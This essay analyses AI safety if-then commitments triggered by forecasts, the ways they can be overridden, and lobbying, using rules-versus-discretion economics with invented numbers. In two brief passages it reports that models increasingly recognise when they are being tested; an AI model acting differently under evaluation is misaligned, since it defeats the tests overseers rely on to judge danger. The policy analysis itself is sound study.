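# Automatic Rules or Overrides: AI Commitments Triggered by Forecasts, and Lobbying to Lift Them

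## What a triggered AI commitment is, and how it can be overridden

A triggered AI commitment is a promise, or a legal duty, to take a stated action with an AI model once a condition set in advance, called the trigger, is met. The action might be to delay the model's release, restrict who can use it, or guard it more closely against theft. Most of these commitments are voluntary promises by AI companies, and people who work on them usually call them if-then commitments.

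An override is a decision to depart from what the trigger prescribes. When the trigger fires, a developer may want an override because it loses money while a finished model sits idle, and a government may want one because it fears falling behind a rival country. Others may want one because the evidence behind the trigger looks wrong. Developers, their competitors, their investors and campaign groups will probably lobby anyone who can authorize an override, so it matters a good deal whether that authority exists and who holds it. Governments have faced much the same problem with budget rules and with regulations from which companies can seek exemption.

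### Where if-then commitments came from

The usual reference is Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or even development if they are not ready. In the paper's example, the trigger is a model's ability to coach a malicious person to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a chemical or biological one. The notes specify a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise, and define a "substantial" chance as more than roughly 10 percent. Once a model can do this, the developer may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only if a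 terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

Triggered commitments appeal partly because people who expect dangerous AI soon and people who doubt it will ever come can sign the same text. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that such commitments need not slow AI development until the condition is met, apart from the cost of designing and running the tests. Most of the burden therefore arrives all at once, on the day the condition is met.

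Karnofsky had worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through the marriage. In November 2024 the news outlet Transformer credited Karnofsky, METR, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the UK government with work on it. A 2024 policy paper in *Science*, by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, also recommended if-then commitments. The online essay *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* calls that paper a piece of the solution, but questions whether anyone who races to the brink can count on stopping there.

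If-then commitments have since become common. Twelve companies published or updated a frontier AI safety framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In these frameworks, developers explain how they plan to manage severe risks, and many of the actions they promise are if-then commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, tie safeguards to named levels of capability. Few companies state risk thresholds as numbers, as aviation and nuclear regulators do, and outside checks on compliance remain scarce. Some proposals for governments also use if-then commitments. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026) includes thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, with government action if developers exceed one.

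### Triggers that wait for an ability, and triggers that predict it

In Karnofsky's version, the trigger is a model ability that a tester can, at least in principle, observe. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations under such commitments as "tripwires rather than forecasts". The parties settle who must do what once the model has the ability, without having to predict when that will happen.

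A forecast trigger acts on a prediction instead of an observed event. The clearest proposal is the economist Abaluck's *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026). An outside agency would run a set of AI forecasting models with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would independently estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. If the headline probability rose above a set threshold, regulators would pause frontier development until it fell back below. Abaluck wants each forecast to be specified as precisely as a contract on a prediction market. One example is the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029, given that OpenAI deploys a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards.

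A second proposal sets a ceiling on estimated danger. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* appeared in August 2026, after more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had called for tools to pace AI development. According to Gan (2026) in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, one of its options is to cap the existential risk each company may create, for example at 1 percent a month, as judged by third-party assessors. Gan calculates that a hazard of 1 percent a month, sustained for a year, gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

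The main argument for forecast triggers is that they can fire while the next model is still being planned. A trigger based on observed abilities can fire only after someone has trained and tested the model, when the weights already exist and could be stolen. Abaluck adds that measured abilities may be poor proxies for danger, so the dangerous change could occur in something nobody was measuring.

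The price is weaker evidence, because nobody can examine a probability the way a tester can examine a model. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) looked at forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. These forecasts had no track record, since the event had not happened. They cite an older analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Forecasters and AI companies also share social networks and incentives, so their errors may all be in the same direction, and a published forecast can change the outcome it predicts by attracting money or regulators. Sarma and colleagues would instead tie triggers to observable indicators, such as AI systems that complete multiweek software projects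 on their own, and would base security measures mainly on demonstrated capabilities.

It is less clear how much of this applies to a narrow question about one model. Events can settle such a question within months, and a panel that forecasts many of them builds a track record. But some conditional forecasts can never be checked. In the GPT-7 example, a high forecast leads to a pause, so the deployment without safeguards never happens and nobody learns whether the forecast was right. Abaluck proposes having the forecasting models also predict more common events, such as release dates and benchmark scores, and checking their accuracy on those.

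Observed triggers are also harder to apply than they sound. The decisive experiment for Karnofsky's trigger would involve building a weapon, so testers mostly set easier tasks. A model that fails these probably lacks the ability, but passing them doesn't establish that a model has it. Testers may also miss an ability because they prompted the model badly, or mistake memorised answers for ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models have increasingly learned to distinguish tests from real use. Some developers therefore leave a buffer and act when tests suggest that the ability is near. A trigger with a buffer rests partly on a prediction, though a shorter-term one than Abaluck's.

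### A running example: 30 percent and 90 days

Suppose that, under a developer's promise or a law, an independent panel estimates the probability that each new model will have a stated dangerous ability, such as Karnofsky's weapons coaching, before the model comes into use. An administrator pools the panelists' estimates into one number. If that number passes 30 percent, the developer must hold the model (keep it out of use) for 90 days.

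The 30 percent is the chance that the model has the ability, not the chance of a disaster, so it can't be compared directly with the AI Futures Project's 1 percent a month, or with the 10 percent yearly risk of extinction at which Abaluck says immediate action is needed. The rule for how long the hold lasts is simpler than in Abaluck's scheme, where the pause lasts until the forecast comes down.

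Panels of roughly this kind exist. In a May and June 2026 survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62 percent, and the median superforecaster (someone with a proven forecasting record) answered 70 percent. A rule with a 65 percent threshold would therefore have taken effect if it used the superforecasters' median, but not if it used the experts'.

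The pooling method can matter as much. If five panellists answer 10, 20, 28, 45 and 62 percent, the developer must hold the model when the rule uses the mean (33 percent) but may release it when the rule uses the median (28 percent).

A false alarm occurs when the number passes 30 percent even though the model lacks the ability, and the developer loses up to 90 days unnecessarily. A wrongful override occurs when somebody lifts the hold even though the model has the ability.

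### Ways out once the number has passed the line

If the rule uses the mean and the panel reported a mean of 33 percent, the developer still has five ways to release the model within the 90 days.

- A formal waiver. Someone with the authority to do so excuses this one model, and the rule stands for the next. Where the rule itself lays down the grounds and the procedure for this, it contains an escape clause.
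- A suspension. The whole commitment stops applying for a time, to one developer or to all of them. Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary commitments could include a clause like this, letting a company stop adhering if someone outside the commitments came close to building more capable models.
- A rewritten rule. The company or the legislature moves the line from 30 to 40 percent, or cuts the hold to two weeks.
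- A finding that the trigger was not met. A reviewer decides that one panellist had a conflict of interest, or that the panel's question described an earlier version of the model, or that the median was the proper measure all along.
- Plain non-compliance. The developer releases the model anyway and takes whatever consequences follow, which for a voluntary promise may be little more than bad press.

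Only the waiver and the suspension show on the record that the trigger fired and that someone chose to set the action aside. A finding leaves no record of an override because the rule appears to have been followed, and there is ample room for such findings in AI. Mengesha and colleagues note that published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

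Rewriting a commitment is also hard to judge because developers sometimes need to do it for honest reasons. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of the tests and safeguards then in use could look ill-conceived within a year or two. A developer correcting a bad threshold publishes the same sort of document as one evading a good threshold. The timing helps somewhat to distinguish them, since a change made a year before any model nears the threshold is easier to believe than one made the week after the panel reports.

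Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary AI commitments unevenly. Mengesha and colleagues expect commercial pressure to override voluntary restraint where nobody verifies or enforces it. The forum post *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* proposes a forecasting question about non-compliance: if a leading developer has a model by the end of 2026 that would meet OpenAI's "critical" threshold for weapons of mass destruction, will at least one company with such a model renege on a material safety commitment by the end of 2027?

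Someone can also override a rule by imposing the action when the trigger has not fired. In the example, this would happen if the panel reported 22 percent and an official ordered the 90-day hold anyway. Something close to this happened in 2025, when several developers applied heightened safeguards to new models. According to Bengio and colleagues, some had seen early warning alerts, and others could not rule out that further testing would show that a model had crossed the threshold. How far these count as overrides depends on how each company worded its rule, because a rule with a buffer may already require action in doubtful cases. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a 2025 forum post, argues for a clearer override. It holds that AI models have now done, or nearly done, the things that a cautious person in 2020 would have listed as conditions for a pause, and that companies should therefore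 pause as if they had made the promise then.

### Two places to press

Interested parties, meaning anyone who gains or loses from whether the developer holds back the model, can try to influence either the trigger or the override. The trigger depends on who sits on the panel, what exactly its members are asked, what information they see, how the administrator pools their answers, and where the threshold is set.

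Developers can ask for a waiver, and they can also try to keep the forecast below 30 percent in the first place. Abaluck expects that some would hide information from the forecasters and proposes penalties up to criminal liability. Funding from interested parties has already caused problems for measurements of AI ability. Sarma and colleagues recount that OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

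Campaign groups can lobby at the same two points. They can push for a lower threshold or object to panellists with industry ties, and they can fight a waiver or demand a hold at 22 percent. Their motives may be better or worse than a developer's in a given case, but an official who can lift or impose a hold will be lobbied by both sides.

There is no settled answer on who that official should be. Under a voluntary commitment, it is normally the developer. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* (2026) says that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, not any single lab, company or special interest group. That would rule out a developer granting its own waivers, but it leaves open whether a minister, a regulator, a court, a legislature or nobody should grant them.

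There are three basic arrangements for responding to the panel's 33 percent forecast. Under an automatic rule, the developer holds the model for 90 days and nobody has the authority to lift the hold. Under discretion, the forecast is advice, and whoever is in charge decides at the time what to do. The triggers that Sarma and colleagues recommend work roughly like this, since crossing one prompts a reassessment but no fixed action. With an escape clause, the hold applies unless a named authority lifts it, on grounds and by a procedure that the rule set out before anyone knew which model it would affect. The question is which of the three a developer or legislature should choose, knowing that the people affected will lobby.

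## Why a promise made in advance is dropped once the trigger fires

Even an official whom nobody lobbies may want to lift the hold once the panel has reported its 33 percent. The official may be well informed, care only about the public good, and have sincerely supported the hold when the legislature passed the rule. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that the best plan made in advance is no longer the preferred choice when it is time to act. Fischer (1988), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, adds that the term applies only if no new information has appeared in the meantime. An official who lifts a hold because the panel's evidence has turned out to be wrong is therefore correcting a false alarm, which is not time inconsistency.

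### Houses on a flood plain

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the classic account. Suppose it is best for society if nobody builds houses on a certain flood plain, but once houses stand there, it is best to protect them with expensive dams and levees. If people knew the government would never build the dams, they would live elsewhere. But they know it will build them once enough houses are at risk, so unless a law forbids building on the plain, people build houses there and the army's engineers then build the dams.

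Dams protect existing houses, but the expectation that the government will build dams also encourages people to build more houses. By the time the government decides, those houses are there, so it has no reason to weigh that encouragement against building the dams. Kydland and Prescott stress that officials need not be "stupid or evil" for this to happen, and that the bad result doesn't come from short-sightedness.

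The algebra is short. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in two periods, x₁ and x₂ people's choices, and S the welfare of society. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on π₂. A government that chooses π₂ only when the second period arrives treats x₁ as fixed and sets

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could fix π₂ at the start would add a further term to the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

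This term is the effect of the later policy on the earlier choice. It is zero only if people's early choices don't respond to later policy, or if those choices make no difference to society. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, states the same two conditions in words: expected policy must shape private decisions now, and those decisions must affect other people. AI safeguards seem to meet both, because a developer has to start building them well before the trigger fires, and much of the harm from leaving them out would fall on others.

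Some modern evidence supports the flood-plain story. Hsiao (2023), in *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation in Jakarta*, modelled Jakarta, where the government has proposed a sea wall, and found that the prospect of government protection keeps development on the coast and limits migration inland even over the long run. The result is simulated, so it shows how large the effect could be under the model's assumptions.

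Banking offers a case closer to an AI trigger. In *Rules vs. Discretion*, Buol and Vaughan (2003) imagine supervisors who announce that they will close any bank whose capital (the owners' stake) falls below 5 percent of its assets. When a bank falls below that line, the supervisors can avoid the costs of liquidation by leaving it open. Bankers who expect this will let their banks' capital fall lower. A 1991 US law requires supervisors to take specified steps once a bank's capital ratio drops below set thresholds.

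### Inflation with nothing to show for it

The best-known application is to central banks. In the model of Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, unemployment falls below its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected. The central bank dislikes inflation but would also like unemployment to be below normal, so it is tempted to spring a surprise. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, use a simpler loss function:

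z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ).

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expect, a measures how much inflation hurts, and b measures the benefit of a surprise. If the bank takes expectations as given, it minimises the loss by choosing π = b/a. But people can work this out, so they expect b/a, the surprise disappears, and society is left with a loss of b²/(2a). Under a binding rule of zero inflation there is no surprise either, but the loss is zero. Discretion therefore produces higher inflation than the rule, with the same employment.

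With a = 1 and b = 4, for example, discretion gives 4 percent inflation and a loss of 8. A bank that convinced everyone it would keep inflation at zero, and then chose 4 percent, would have a loss of −8 (a gain). That is better than it would do under the rule, so its promise is hard to believe.

### A developer deciding whether to prepare

In an AI version of the running example, the 90-day hold now applies only to a developer that lacks adequate safeguards when the trigger fires. Building them in advance costs the developer 6. Releasing the model without them causes expected harm of 15 to other people. A hold prevents that harm but costs society 20, with 12 falling on the developer and 8 on its customers and others. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity the developer is sure that the trigger will fire.

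| Outcome | Cost to the developer | Loss to society |
|---|---:|---:|
| Developer prepares and releases on time | 6 | 6 |
| Developer does not prepare; regulator waives the hold | 0 | 15 |
| Developer does not prepare; regulator enforces the hold | 12 | 20 |

Once the trigger has fired on an unprepared developer, a well-meaning regulator will waive the hold, because society loses 15 if the hold is waived and 20 if it is enforced. The developer foresees this and saves 6 by not preparing, so society loses 15. If the hold were certain, the developer would prepare, because it would lose 6 by preparing and 12 under a hold. Society would then lose only 6, and the hold would never take place.

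Gersbach and Glazer, in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, describe much the same behaviour in environmental regulation. Firms that expect a rule can refuse to invest in ways to comply more cheaply, which leaves the regulator little choice but to drop it. They show that tradeable permits can solve this problem where an emissions tax may fail. For AI, the pressure to drop a commitment would presumably be worst if every leading developer were unprepared when the trigger fired, because holding back all their models at once would deprive the public of far more than holding back one.

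The developer doesn't need to be certain of the hold to prepare for it. If it expects a waiver with probability p, it prepares as long as 12(1 − p) is more than 6, which means the chance of a waiver must be below one half. If it also thinks there is only an 80 percent chance that the trigger will fire, the chance of a waiver must be below 37.5 percent. An occasional override therefore need not destroy the incentive to prepare, but an override that the developer can bring about by turning up without safeguards and pointing to the losses from waiting could.

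A shorter hold might be easier to believe. If costs are proportional to the hold's length and a shorter hold still averts the harm, any hold between 45 and 67 days would work without a binding rule. It would cost the developer more than 6 and society less than 15, so the regulator would be willing to enforce it. But it is doubtful whether a shorter hold would still avert the harm.

The benefit of certainty also depends on whether the developer can respond. Compared with a waiver, the automatic rule leaves society 9 better off if the developer prepares, and 5 worse off if it fails to prepare even under the rule. With these numbers, the rule is worth having if it gets the developer to prepare at least 5/14 of the time, or about 36 percent.

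A little evidence on this comes from inside a company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 post written while he worked at Anthropic, Karnofsky says that the company's safety policy made its models harder to misuse, but that the urgency faded when the next set of safeguards looked out of reach. He isn't a neutral source, but the pattern he describes fits the example. If safeguards cost 14 instead of 6, even a hold that was certain to happen wouldn't persuade the developer to build them.

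In a separate simulation, preparing early also looks better than delaying late. Gan compared rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works. Minimum requirements that moved computing power into safety research early cut the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, while rules that delayed development late did not reduce it consistently. Late delay helped under some assumptions, such as when safety research becomes more productive as models become more capable.

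### Changed minds, short sight and rivals

People also break promises because their preferences change. *Quantum Barro--Gordon Game in Monetary Economics* (2017) traces this explanation to the economist Robert Strotz and separates it from Kydland and Prescott's, in which preferences stay the same. Suppose a hold costs society only 10, so a regulator who counts the harm of 15 in full would enforce it. A new minister who gives that harm half the weight would count it as 7.5, which is less than 10, and waive the hold. A chief executive who sincerely promised restraint two years ago might do the same now that the company has a finished model and a launch date.

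Stokey suspects that incompetence and pressure from special interests, more than time inconsistency, cause many of the biggest policy blunders. In her model, far-sighted and short-sighted governments take office at random, and a simple rule is worth having if a short-sighted one is likely enough.

A binding rule deals with both problems because the later official has no authority to act on a new preference or on the temptation to waive. This is open to objection when the preference changed for a legitimate reason, such as an election. Fischer thinks protecting a central bank from political pressure is worthwhile but concedes that it is hard to reconcile with democratic decision making.

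Holding a model back also does less good when rivals have not stopped. Suppose a competitor will release an equally dangerous model within the same 90 days, so that holding the first developer's model averts only 3 of the 15 in harm. A hold that costs society 10 is then no longer worthwhile. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Anthropic gave roughly this reason when, in 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause. Binding the first developer more tightly would make it keep its promise but would do little to reduce the harm, so the remedy is to bind the rivals as well.

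*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives some support for binding more than one company. It models one company that develops a general-purpose technology and a second that fine-tunes it. In some cases, minimum safety standards leave both companies better off and make the product safer, because each can rely on the other's effort. But a weak standard placed only on the second company can lead the first to cut its own investment, making the product less safe than with no regulation. The two companies are partners in one product, so the result applies only loosely to competing developers.

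These reasons are hard to tell apart, because a developer that has lost patience can still blame competition from its rivals. It helps to ask whether the developer would accept the hold if its rivals faced the same one.

### Whether reputation can do the work of a rule

The main reply to Kydland and Prescott is that officials and companies have reputations to protect. Developers won't believe the next threat from a regulator who has waived a hold once. If that loss of credibility is large enough, the regulator will enforce the hold without any rule.

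Barro and Gordon showed in their 1983 paper that a central bank keeps its promise only if the gain from breaking it today is no greater than the discounted loss from being distrusted afterwards. In their model, people distrust the bank for one period after it cheats. With a = 1 and b = 4, cheating on a zero-inflation promise gains the bank 8 now and leads to a later loss worth 8q, where q is the weight it gives to the next period. Because q is less than 1, the gain is larger and the bank cheats. The best promise it can keep is inflation of (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q), which is about 0.2 percent if q is 0.9 and 1.3 percent if q is 0.5. Reputation therefore supports a weaker promise than a rule would, and a much weaker one if the bank gives little weight to the next period.

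In the AI example, waiving the hold gains society 5 today (20 minus 15). In each later round in which developers no longer prepare, society loses 15 instead of 6, which is 9 more. Let δ be the weight the regulator gives to the next round, including the chance that there will be a comparable one. If a waiver destroys the regulator's credibility for one round, it will enforce the hold as long as 9δ is at least 5, so δ must be at least 0.56. If the credibility never comes back, the condition is

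9δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 5,

and δ need only be about 0.36. On these numbers reputation does rather well.

Fischer also points to historical evidence that central banks in Germany, Japan and Switzerland kept inflation low while they had discretion. Britain and the United States even forced prices down after major wars to return to their old gold parities. He describes a partial substitute for a rule, appointing an official who dislikes inflation more than the public does. The equivalent here would be a regulator who counted harm at more than four-thirds of its true value, and so would enforce the hold.

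But central banks make the same kind of decision many times, the public sees the inflation figures, and the institutions last for decades. Conditions are less favourable for AI triggers. If they fire rarely, or regulators change jobs often, the chance of a comparable next round under the same regulator may be only 30 percent. Then δ can't exceed 0.3, and even a permanent loss of credibility isn't enough to make the regulator keep the promise. Fast technical change makes this worse, because a regulator can say the next model is too different for the last waiver to set a precedent.

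The problem is even worse when everyone knows which round is the last. The regulator has no reputation to protect in that round, so it waives the rule. Everyone foresees this, so the regulator has no reason to enforce the rule in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. AI policy would be in roughly this situation if both sides expected one coming generation of models to be decisive.

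High stakes have a similar effect. Suppose society would lose 60 by holding one especially valuable model, while the harm is still 15 and later cases are ordinary. Waiving the hold now gains 45. Losing credibility for one round could never outweigh that gain, and losing it permanently would do so only if δ were at least 0.83. Barro and Gordon noted in 1981 that a single period of unusual temptation can break a reputation that had held until then. This is awkward for AI, because the model a developer most wants to release may also be the one for which the hold matters most.

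Reputation also works only if people can see when a promise has been broken. Stokey compares a central bank that fixes its exchange rate, which everyone can observe, with one that targets money growth, which the public can only infer from inflation. The exchange rate can be the better choice even if it controls inflation less closely. When the public has only a noisy signal, it will sometimes punish a bank that kept its word. By the same logic, a published panel forecast has an advantage over a private test, even if the test measures danger somewhat better. A developer that openly seeks a waiver risks its reputation, but one that obtains a technical finding that the trigger was never met may not.

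Developers may also share a reputation. After Anthropic changed its policy, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some outsiders dismissed the safety commitments of AI labs in general. With a shared reputation, a company bears only part of the damage from breaking a promise and gets only part of the credit for keeping one.

### Restrictions that a regulator would still want later

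A regulator may be able to avoid the problem by choosing a restriction it will not want to lift. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns about a technology's dangers both by scaling it up and by waiting. Scaling is irreversible, and the firm is more willing to take risks than society is. They prove that a cap on how far the firm may scale in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in, gives the best guaranteed result across the range of things the firm might know or want. If the number of possible technology levels is finite, the cap is also the only time-consistent policy with this guarantee. Roughly, the cap always matches the pace the regulator would itself choose on current evidence, so the regulator does not need a promise to keep it in place.

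This doesn't solve the preparation problem. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for dangers that society learns to control over time, but in their model the speed of that progress depends on the scale of the technology and the time elapsed, not on how much the firm spends on safeguards. Their model therefore doesn't cover a firm that neglects safeguards in the hope of lenient treatment.

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that anyone could see when an official departed from them. They suggested that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years, which would make discretion almost impossible. Such a delay would be a problem for AI, since a rule's tests and safeguards may be outdated by the time it takes effect. Kydland and Prescott also allowed for faster changes in emergencies, but did not say who would decide what counts as an emergency.

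## What an automatic rule costs when the forecast is wrong

A hold that nobody can lift gives developers a reason to prepare, but it stays in force even when the panel has made a mistake. Testers may finish only after the trigger has fired, and events occur that the drafters did not foresee. An official who can respond to these will sometimes do better than one who can't.

### How much an override could add

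Suppose that when the trigger fires, the danger is real 60 percent of the time. Holding a dangerous model averts harm of 100 and costs 20, so it is worth 80 net. In a false alarm the hold costs 20 and averts nothing. These are again invented numbers, on a different scale from those in the preparation example. Each time the trigger fires, the automatic rule is worth on average

0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 20 = 40.

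An override that lifted the commitment in every false alarm, and at no other time, would avoid the loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8 and raise the value from 40 to 48. Flexibility is therefore worth at most 8. If later evidence reveals only half of the false alarms, it is worth 4.

A 60 percent share of real dangers is compatible with a threshold of 30 percent, since the panel will report 33 percent for some models and 90 percent for others. If its forecasts are right on average, those above the threshold have a mean of 60 percent. For any share p of real dangers, the automatic rule is worth 100p − 20 and a perfect override is worth 80p, so the option to override can add at most 20(1 − p).

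| Danger is real when the trigger fires | Automatic rule | Perfect override | Most that flexibility adds | Added if evidence exposes half the false alarms |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 70 | 72 | 2 | 1 |
| 60% | 40 | 48 | 8 | 4 |
| 30% | 10 | 24 | 14 | 7 |
| 20% | 0 | 16 | 16 | 8 |

Below 20 percent, the automatic rule does more harm than good, and the legislature should scrap the trigger or raise its threshold. An override is therefore most valuable when the rule does only slightly more good than harm. Forecasts of this kind have little or no track record, as Sarma and colleagues pointed out, so it is hard to say which row a real panel would be in.

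A more accurate panel can save much of what an override would. For every 60 dangerous models, the panel in the second row also catches 40 harmless ones. If it still caught all 60, but 90 percent of the models it caught were dangerous, it would catch only about 7 harmless ones. That would save 6.7 per original trigger, compared with 8 for the perfect override.

The threshold can also be too high. With these stakes, a hold is worthwhile for any forecast above 20 percent, so a 30 percent threshold lets through some models that society would do better to hold. An official who imposed a hold at a forecast of 22 percent would produce an average gain of 2.

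### Evidence that arrives during the hold

An override avoids only the cost of the days left in the hold. If the evidence arrives on day 45 of 90 and the cost builds up evenly, half of the 20 has already been incurred. Exposing half of the false alarms then saves 2 instead of 4.

The evidence can also be wrong. Lifting the hold on a dangerous model loses 80, while keeping it on a harmless one loses 20, so an official should lift the hold only if the probability of danger has fallen below 20 percent. That probability starts at 60 percent, so the odds of danger must fall from 3:2 to below 1:4. This requires evidence more than six times as likely to appear if the model is harmless as if it is dangerous.

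Suppose a follow-up test clears half of the harmless models and 5 percent of the dangerous ones. A model that passes has a 13 percent chance of being dangerous, so the official should lift the hold. Lifting holds on models that pass saves 0.4 × 0.5 × 20 = 4 per trigger and loses 0.6 × 0.05 × 80 = 2.4, a net gain of only 1.6 over the automatic rule. If the test cleared 10 percent of the dangerous models, the loss would be 4.8, and lifting holds based on the test would be worse than the automatic rule. Error rates that high seem quite possible, since Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

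If drafters know in advance which test would settle the matter, they don't need an override at all. They can write that the developer must hold the model unless it passes. Economists call this a contingent rule, and in their models it beats both a simple rule and discretion. Alesina and Stella (2010), in *The Politics of Monetary Policy*, give a compact version. A shock ε, which the central bank can partly offset, hits the economy after people have formed their expectations. The best rule sets inflation at

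−bε/(1 + b),

where b is the weight on output. Under discretion the bank adds a constant bk to this, where k is the gap between the output it wants and the normal level. The contingent rule therefore steadies the economy just as well and avoids the extra inflation.

But people have to be able to observe ε to check that the bank followed the rule. Alesina and Stella point out that checking is especially difficult when the rule depends on the bank's own expectations of future shocks. For AI, this counts against exceptions such as "unless the regulator expects the safeguards to be adequate", which would leave the regulator with discretion. An exception tied to a published test result is much easier to check. But adding many such exceptions can make a rule more complex and less transparent, as Debrun and Jonung (2020) observe has happened with efforts to make government budget rules respond to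 more circumstances.

### Circumstances nobody listed

Some events can't go into a contingent rule because nobody foresees them clearly enough. Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, give wars, commodity-price shocks, asset-market panics and transformative inventions as examples. Central banks can learn how to respond to frequent events and write those responses into a rule, but they learn too little from rare ones. Even when an event is partly foreseen, the important part of the response may be unclear. After the stock market crash of October 1987, Flood and Isard write, there was wide agreement on the general response, but little confidence about how much money to leave in the system once prices had steadied. Halac and Yared (2014) similarly point out that fiscal constitutions cannot prescribe a policy for every case.

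A rule may also stop working because the quantity it relies on no longer measures what it used to. Milton Friedman argued for a fixed growth rate of the money supply, and the US Federal Reserve tried a version of this from about 1980. According to Frankel (2019), it had to give up in 1982 because the demand for money had risen sharply. A trigger based on how well a model does on certain tasks could fail in a similar way if those tasks no longer had much to do with danger.

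Unlisted events can matter more than ordinary false alarms. Suppose that once in every 20 triggers, holding the model harms society by 400 instead of 20, perhaps because hospitals urgently need it to repair software that criminals are attacking. The danger is still real with probability 0.6, so the hold averts an expected harm of 60, leaving a net loss of 340. The power to lift the hold only in these emergencies is worth 340/20 = 17 per trigger, twice as much as the power to lift it in every ordinary false alarm. The official would sometimes release a dangerous model, but given these numbers, lifting the hold would still be the right decision.

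A lot depends here on the guess of one in 20. At one in 200, the same power would be worth only 1.7.

### A simple rule with discretion after large shocks

Flood and Isard propose that a central bank follow a simple rule in normal times and override it when a large, poorly understood shock arrives. Leaving out one source of noise, their loss function is

L = (π − πᵉ − k + u)² + aπ².

As before, π and πᵉ are actual and expected inflation, and k is how far above its normal level the bank wants output to be. The shock to output, u, has mean zero, and a is the weight on inflation. People form their expectations before u appears.

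If the bank always keeps inflation at zero, the expected loss is k² + V, where V is the variance of the shock. Under discretion the bank offsets part of each shock, but people now expect inflation of k/a, and the expected loss is

(1 + a)k²/a + aV/(1 + a).

The rule is better when shocks are small compared with the temptation k, and discretion is better when they are large.

Under the mixed strategy, the bank keeps inflation at zero unless u exceeds some threshold in either direction. If q is the probability that u stays within the threshold, expected inflation falls from k/a to (1 − q)k/(a + q). The bank still has the freedom to act when that freedom is most useful.

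Let a = 1 and k = 5, and let u be equally likely to take any value between −9 and 9. The expected loss is 52 under the rigid rule and 63.5 under discretion. If the bank overrides the rule only when the shock exceeds 6 in either direction, which happens a third of the time, the expected loss is 47.5. Expected inflation is then 1, compared with 5 under discretion. Flood and Isard note that the rigid rule beats this mixed policy if k is large or the shocks are small.

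They keep the bank to the threshold with a fixed penalty for each departure from the rule, such as smaller bonuses or long sessions of testimony before Congress. This penalty does not quite produce their symmetric threshold, because the bank would like higher output even in normal times and so would override the rule sooner for a bad shock than for a good shock of the same size. Lohmann (1990) corrected their paper in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, and Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, notes that the best thresholds in his own model are not symmetric. The general result, that a mixture can beat both alternatives, does not depend on symmetry.

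Flood and Isard concede that the right penalty may have to be found by experiment. This is a bigger problem for AI than for central banks, because triggers that rarely fire leave few chances to experiment.

### An override at a fixed cost

In 1992 Lohmann divided the two roles between different people. In this scheme the government appoints an inflation-averse central banker of the kind Fischer described, leaves the banker alone in normal times, and can override the banker at a fixed cost c. Eijffinger and Schaling (1995), in *The ultimate determinants of central bank independence*, describe such a banker as having society's loss function with the inflation term multiplied by 1 + ε, where ε is above zero. They note that Lohmann measures the bank's independence by the cost of overriding it.

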